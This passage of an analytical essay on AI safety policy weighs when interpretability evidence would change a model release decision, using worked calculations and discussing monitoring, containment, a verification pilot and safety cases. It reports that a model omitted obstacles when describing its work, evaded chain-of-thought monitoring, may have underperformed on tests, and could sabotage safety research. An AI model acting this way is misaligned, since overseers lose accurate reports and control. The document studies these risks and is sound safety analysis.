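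OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes its system card. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors that read both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

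GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says one risk at this level is that a model could corrupt the research behind later safety decisions through contributions that look like ordinary work. Monitors that watch a model's actions are worst at recognizing this kind of conduct. OpenAI responded with broader misalignment monitoring, stronger containment during internal training and testing, and tighter limits on access to the model's less restricted versions.

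Mowshowitz thought these measures would not be enough when it mattered most. He also suspected that the model's biology scores had barely improved because it had recognized some of the tests and underperformed on them. Ordinary variation between models could also explain this, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

In September, OpenAI had promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

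## When would missing interpretability evidence change a decision?

Missing interpretability evidence would change a release decision if an internal test could realistically have produced strong enough evidence to stop the release. This is most likely when behavioral tests are poor at exposing a model that conceals its aims, because the developer then has little other evidence. Even a fairly accurate internal test adds little if behavioral tests already expose such models well.

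### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Releasing a model brings a benefit of B, but if the model has a hidden objective, releasing it also causes a loss of L. If p is the probability that the model has a hidden objective, the expected value of releasing it is B − pL, so the developer should release only if p is below B/L. Here B is a tenth of L, so the threshold is 10%. The developer has an internal test that detects 80% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 5% of models without one. Its errors are independent of those of the behavioral tests.

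In the first case, a model with a hidden objective would pass the behavioral tests as often as a sound one, so a pass leaves p at its starting value of 5%. The chance that the internal test raises an alarm is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875.

After an alarm, p is 0.04 / 0.0875, or about 46%, and the developer holds the release.

Without the test, the developer would have released the model. With it, the developer avoids the loss L in 4% of cases and gives up the benefit B in 8.75%. The test is therefore worth 0.04L − 0.0875B, or about 0.031L, which is nearly a third of B.

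Suppose the developer changes the architecture, and the test detects only 30% of hidden objectives until researchers adapt it. An alarm still stops the release, because it raises p to 24%. But the test now misses most hidden objectives, so its value falls to about 0.009L.

In the second case, the behavioral tests discriminate well, and passing them lowers p to 1.1%, as in the earlier example of an audit that few models with hidden objectives would pass. An alarm from the full-strength test raises p to 15% and stops the release, but the test is worth only about 0.003L because p is already low before it is run. At 30% detection, an alarm raises p to only about 6%, which would not change the developer's decision to release the model.

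| Behavioral tests | Internal detection rate | p before the internal test | p after an alarm | Release stopped? | Value of the internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not discriminate | 80% | 5% | 46% | Yes | 0.031L |
| Do not discriminate | 30% | 5% | 24% | Yes | 0.009L |
| Discriminate well | 80% | 1.1% | 15% | Yes | 0.003L |
| Discriminate well | 30% | 1.1% | 6% | No | 0 |

More generally, if d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and t the threshold B/L, an alarm stops the release when

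d/f > (t / (1 − t)) × ((1 − p) / p).

An alarm would stop the release only if the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate (d/f) exceeds about 2.1 in the first case and about 10 in the second. The full-strength test has a ratio of 16, so its alarm would stop the release in both cases. The weakened test has a ratio of 6, so its alarm would stop the release only in the first. A lag could also make the test useless for this decision by increasing false alarms. With 80% detection and 40% false alarms, the ratio would be 2, and an alarm would not stop the release in either case.

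A developer could also start above the threshold. If the behavioral evidence left p at 15%, the developer would hold the model by default. A clean result from the full-strength test would lower p to 3.6% and allow the release, but a clean result from the weakened test would lower it only to 11.5%. The lag would then delay the release of a model that is probably sound.

### When a lag matters

It is hard to know which case describes a real developer. Behavioral tests probably discriminated fairly well when models were bad at concealment. Apollo Research judged that its results on GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, which seems closer to the first case, although OpenAI also had evidence from internal work.

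The internal test also has to be accurate enough to act on. If it detected 13% of hidden objectives, about the success rate of the natural language autoencoder in the auditing game, its false alarm rate would have to be below about 6% to change the decision in the first case and below 1.3% in the second.

For missing evidence to change a decision, somebody must also be prepared to act. Orgad and colleagues count interpretability work as actionable only if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They think researchers should specify who can act on a finding and how.

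Higher stakes can make a weak test useful. If L were twice as large and B stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the 6% alarm in the last row of the table would stop the release. But a developer may not bear the whole loss. If it counted only a fifth of L, its threshold would be 50%, and even the 46% alarm would not stop the release. Internal evidence could then change which decision is best for the public without changing the company's decision, which is one argument for outside requirements.

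The last condition is that the wait must be short enough. In the first case, restoring the test to full strength adds about 0.022L, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay forfeits less than that, which is a little over a fifth of B. If the model would deliver its benefit evenly over a year, the developer should be willing to wait up to about 2.7 months. In the second case, it should wait no more than 11 days.

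A lag of a few weeks is therefore mostly a scheduling problem. A lag longer than the gap between releases is worse, because the developer has to make several decisions before it has a working test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a tool that took a year to validate would arrive about six releases late. It would still help with later models if the developer kept the same architecture, but if the design changed again, there might never be a validated tool for the current model.

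A late warning still has some value, since the developer could withdraw the model. But by then the model might have generated training data for its successor or written some of the code used to test it.

### When both tests miss the same models

The calculation depends on the two kinds of test making independent errors. Suppose instead that, in the second case, the internal test detects 95% of the hidden objectives that behavioral tests expose, but only 20% of those they miss. Since the behavioral tests expose 80% of them, the overall detection rate is

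0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80,

exactly as before. But the model under review has already passed the behavioral tests, so only the 20% rate applies to it. An alarm would raise p from 1.1% to about 4%, and the release would go ahead. A test that looks excellent in validation could therefore be useless for the decision.

Shared errors do less damage when behavioral tests expose few hidden objectives. If those tests expose only 5%, and the internal test actually detects 80% of all hidden objectives, it must detect at least 79% of the ones the behavioral tests miss.

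The greater danger in that case is that the 80% figure is wrong, because the planted flaws used to measure it may be easy to find by any method. So developers should validate internal tests on model organisms that have already passed behavioral tests.

### Substitutes for the missing evidence

A developer that cannot use internal methods could try to get the same reassurance in other ways, such as containment and monitoring, which can reduce L by limiting the harm a misaligned model could do.

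#### Longer monitored internal use

A period of monitored use is the most direct substitute for interpretability evidence because it produces evidence from real work. To lower p from 5% to 1.1% without other evidence, that period would have to expose about 79% of models with hidden objectives. This is plausible if the models hide their objectives poorly, but optimistic if they detect the monitoring and can delay acting on those objectives.

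Dario Amodei has proposed a related delay, a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train future generations, to allow more time for safety testing and better security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Two weeks might be enough to refit a familiar probe but probably not to validate one on a new design.

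Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

That system also depends partly on internal methods, because it uses classifiers that read the model's activations at every token. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI would have to refit the classifiers for a new architecture, so a lag could weaken the substitute too.

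However, OpenAI extended the monitoring requirement to all of Astra's tool use in August, before the release. It therefore seems to have been running at least one method that reads the model's internals, though it cited no such readings in its published case for Astra's alignment. This fits the view that simple classifiers can be ready long before the methods needed for a full audit.

#### Keeping reasoning readable

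A developer could limit how much reasoning a new architecture lets a model do without writing it out. This limit would help keep behavioral tests informative, so the developer would be less likely to face the first case. It would do little about misconduct that takes hardly any reasoning, and the developer might have to give up a cheaper or more capable design.

The commercial cost is a reason to set such limits jointly. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards. A week before the proposal, Jakub Pachocki had suggested that developers agree on the monitoring improvements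 they would need before crossing each threshold.

#### Holding the new architecture back from high-stakes use

A developer could use the new design for low-stakes work and keep an older model for the rest. Since L is smaller in low-stakes work, the developer can tolerate a higher p. Konrad and colleagues similarly suggest that the same model might be acceptable for low-stakes drafting but prohibited from making diagnoses on its own.

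Restricting a new model because interpretability evidence is missing gives up the most benefit where the model would be most useful, including in the developer's own AI research. A scheming model could also behave perfectly while drafting letters, so good behavior on that task would not justify giving it access to the training code.

#### Building the tools on small versions first

Researchers could train small models with the new architecture, plant flaws in them, and adapt their interpretability methods before the large model is ready. This probably offers the most benefit for the time and effort required, because much of the work can happen during preparations for the main training run without delaying the release.

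But a tool that works on a small model may fail on a large one, since Orgad and colleagues warn that findings from small models and simplified tasks may not carry over to realistic settings. A small model may also be too weak to conceal anything on its own, in which case researchers can test the tool only on flaws they planted. They would still need to check the tool on the full-sized model, but the work on the small model would give them a starting point.

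### A pilot for outside verification

The substitutes are voluntary, and a developer in a hurry may skip them. If regulators required internal evidence, a developer that adopted a new architecture would have to pay for the tools or wait for them. Current proposals do not require such evidence.

The pilot proposed by Seth and Sankarapu would let an outside verifier check a developer's internal evidence for a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with refusal rates and with three kinds of internal evidence:

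- A linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the claimed behavior.
- An activation-patching experiment, which alters parts of the model's computation to find the components it needs in order to refuse.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during that training.

The verifier or another independent body would set minimum results in advance. The probe would have to score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and disabling the components would have to change refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The verifier would then repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights sealed, using a fixed amount of computing time, perhaps one day on a single high-end chip. It would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the developer's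 results.

The pilot would need little computing power, but access to the models is harder to get. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters is not yet practical in secure environments, and developers may not want to share the version from before safety training. The pilot would therefore start with models smaller than the ones that cause the most concern.

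Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that the pilot could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. A verifier might reproduce a probe's score perfectly even if the probe missed the mechanism that matters. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree makes this less likely, but a developer could still train its model to produce tidy internal evidence.

The pilot would also be limited to claims that the verifier can check on examples the developer has not seen. A claim that the model refuses to help with weapons meets this requirement, but a claim that it has no unknown hidden objective does not easily meet it. The pilot would begin with claims that behavioral tests can already largely check, so success would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but not yet that they need it.

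Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, such pilots were no better than well-designed behavioral tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

### Amodei's 2027 goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described a more ambitious aim, something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding problems such as deception and power-seeking. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models.

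Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

Anthropic's published work in 2026 still fell well short of the goal. Methods that examine a model's internals had become a regular part of the company's audits, but its best tool missed the planted objective in most runs of the auditing game.

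In 2025, Amodei opposed making interpretability scans mandatory because the practice was too new to know what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Disclosure would demand little of companies, but one that does very little could comply by saying so.

His plan for gaining time would require a larger sacrifice. He hoped export controls on chips would give the United States a one- or two-year lead over China, and that it could use part of that lead to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. The main technical objection, which Neel Nanda raised, is that extra time may not produce a tool reliable enough to show that a model has no hidden objective. A company with a lead may also prefer to keep it rather than use it for interpretability work.

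By November 2026, Amodei was asking for more binding measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Interpretability is not one of them, but embedded evaluators with the same access as employees could still help, because they might be able to examine internal evidence that outside reviewers rarely see.

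### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star." Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

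The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* recommend tracking whether models recognize tests and setting levels of recognition that would block training. They also recommend hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors.

Under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

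Neither account mentions a mandatory internal test. But a blocking level set in advance would supply what Anthropic's steering experiment lacked, a result that would definitely change a decision. If OpenAI measured test recognition only from what a model writes, it would miss awareness the model doesn't put into words, so the decision could come to depend on an internal measure even if no rule mentions interpretability.

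The drawback of requiring more evidence is slower development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledged that safety cases and stronger requirements for evidence of alignment were slowing the company's releases.

The main objection is that OpenAI would judge its own argument. Its managers could set the blocking levels too high or accept weak evidence under commercial pressure, and outsiders might never know. OpenAI also concedes that it will be difficult to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them and still have no rule about what internal evidence it needs before releasing a model.
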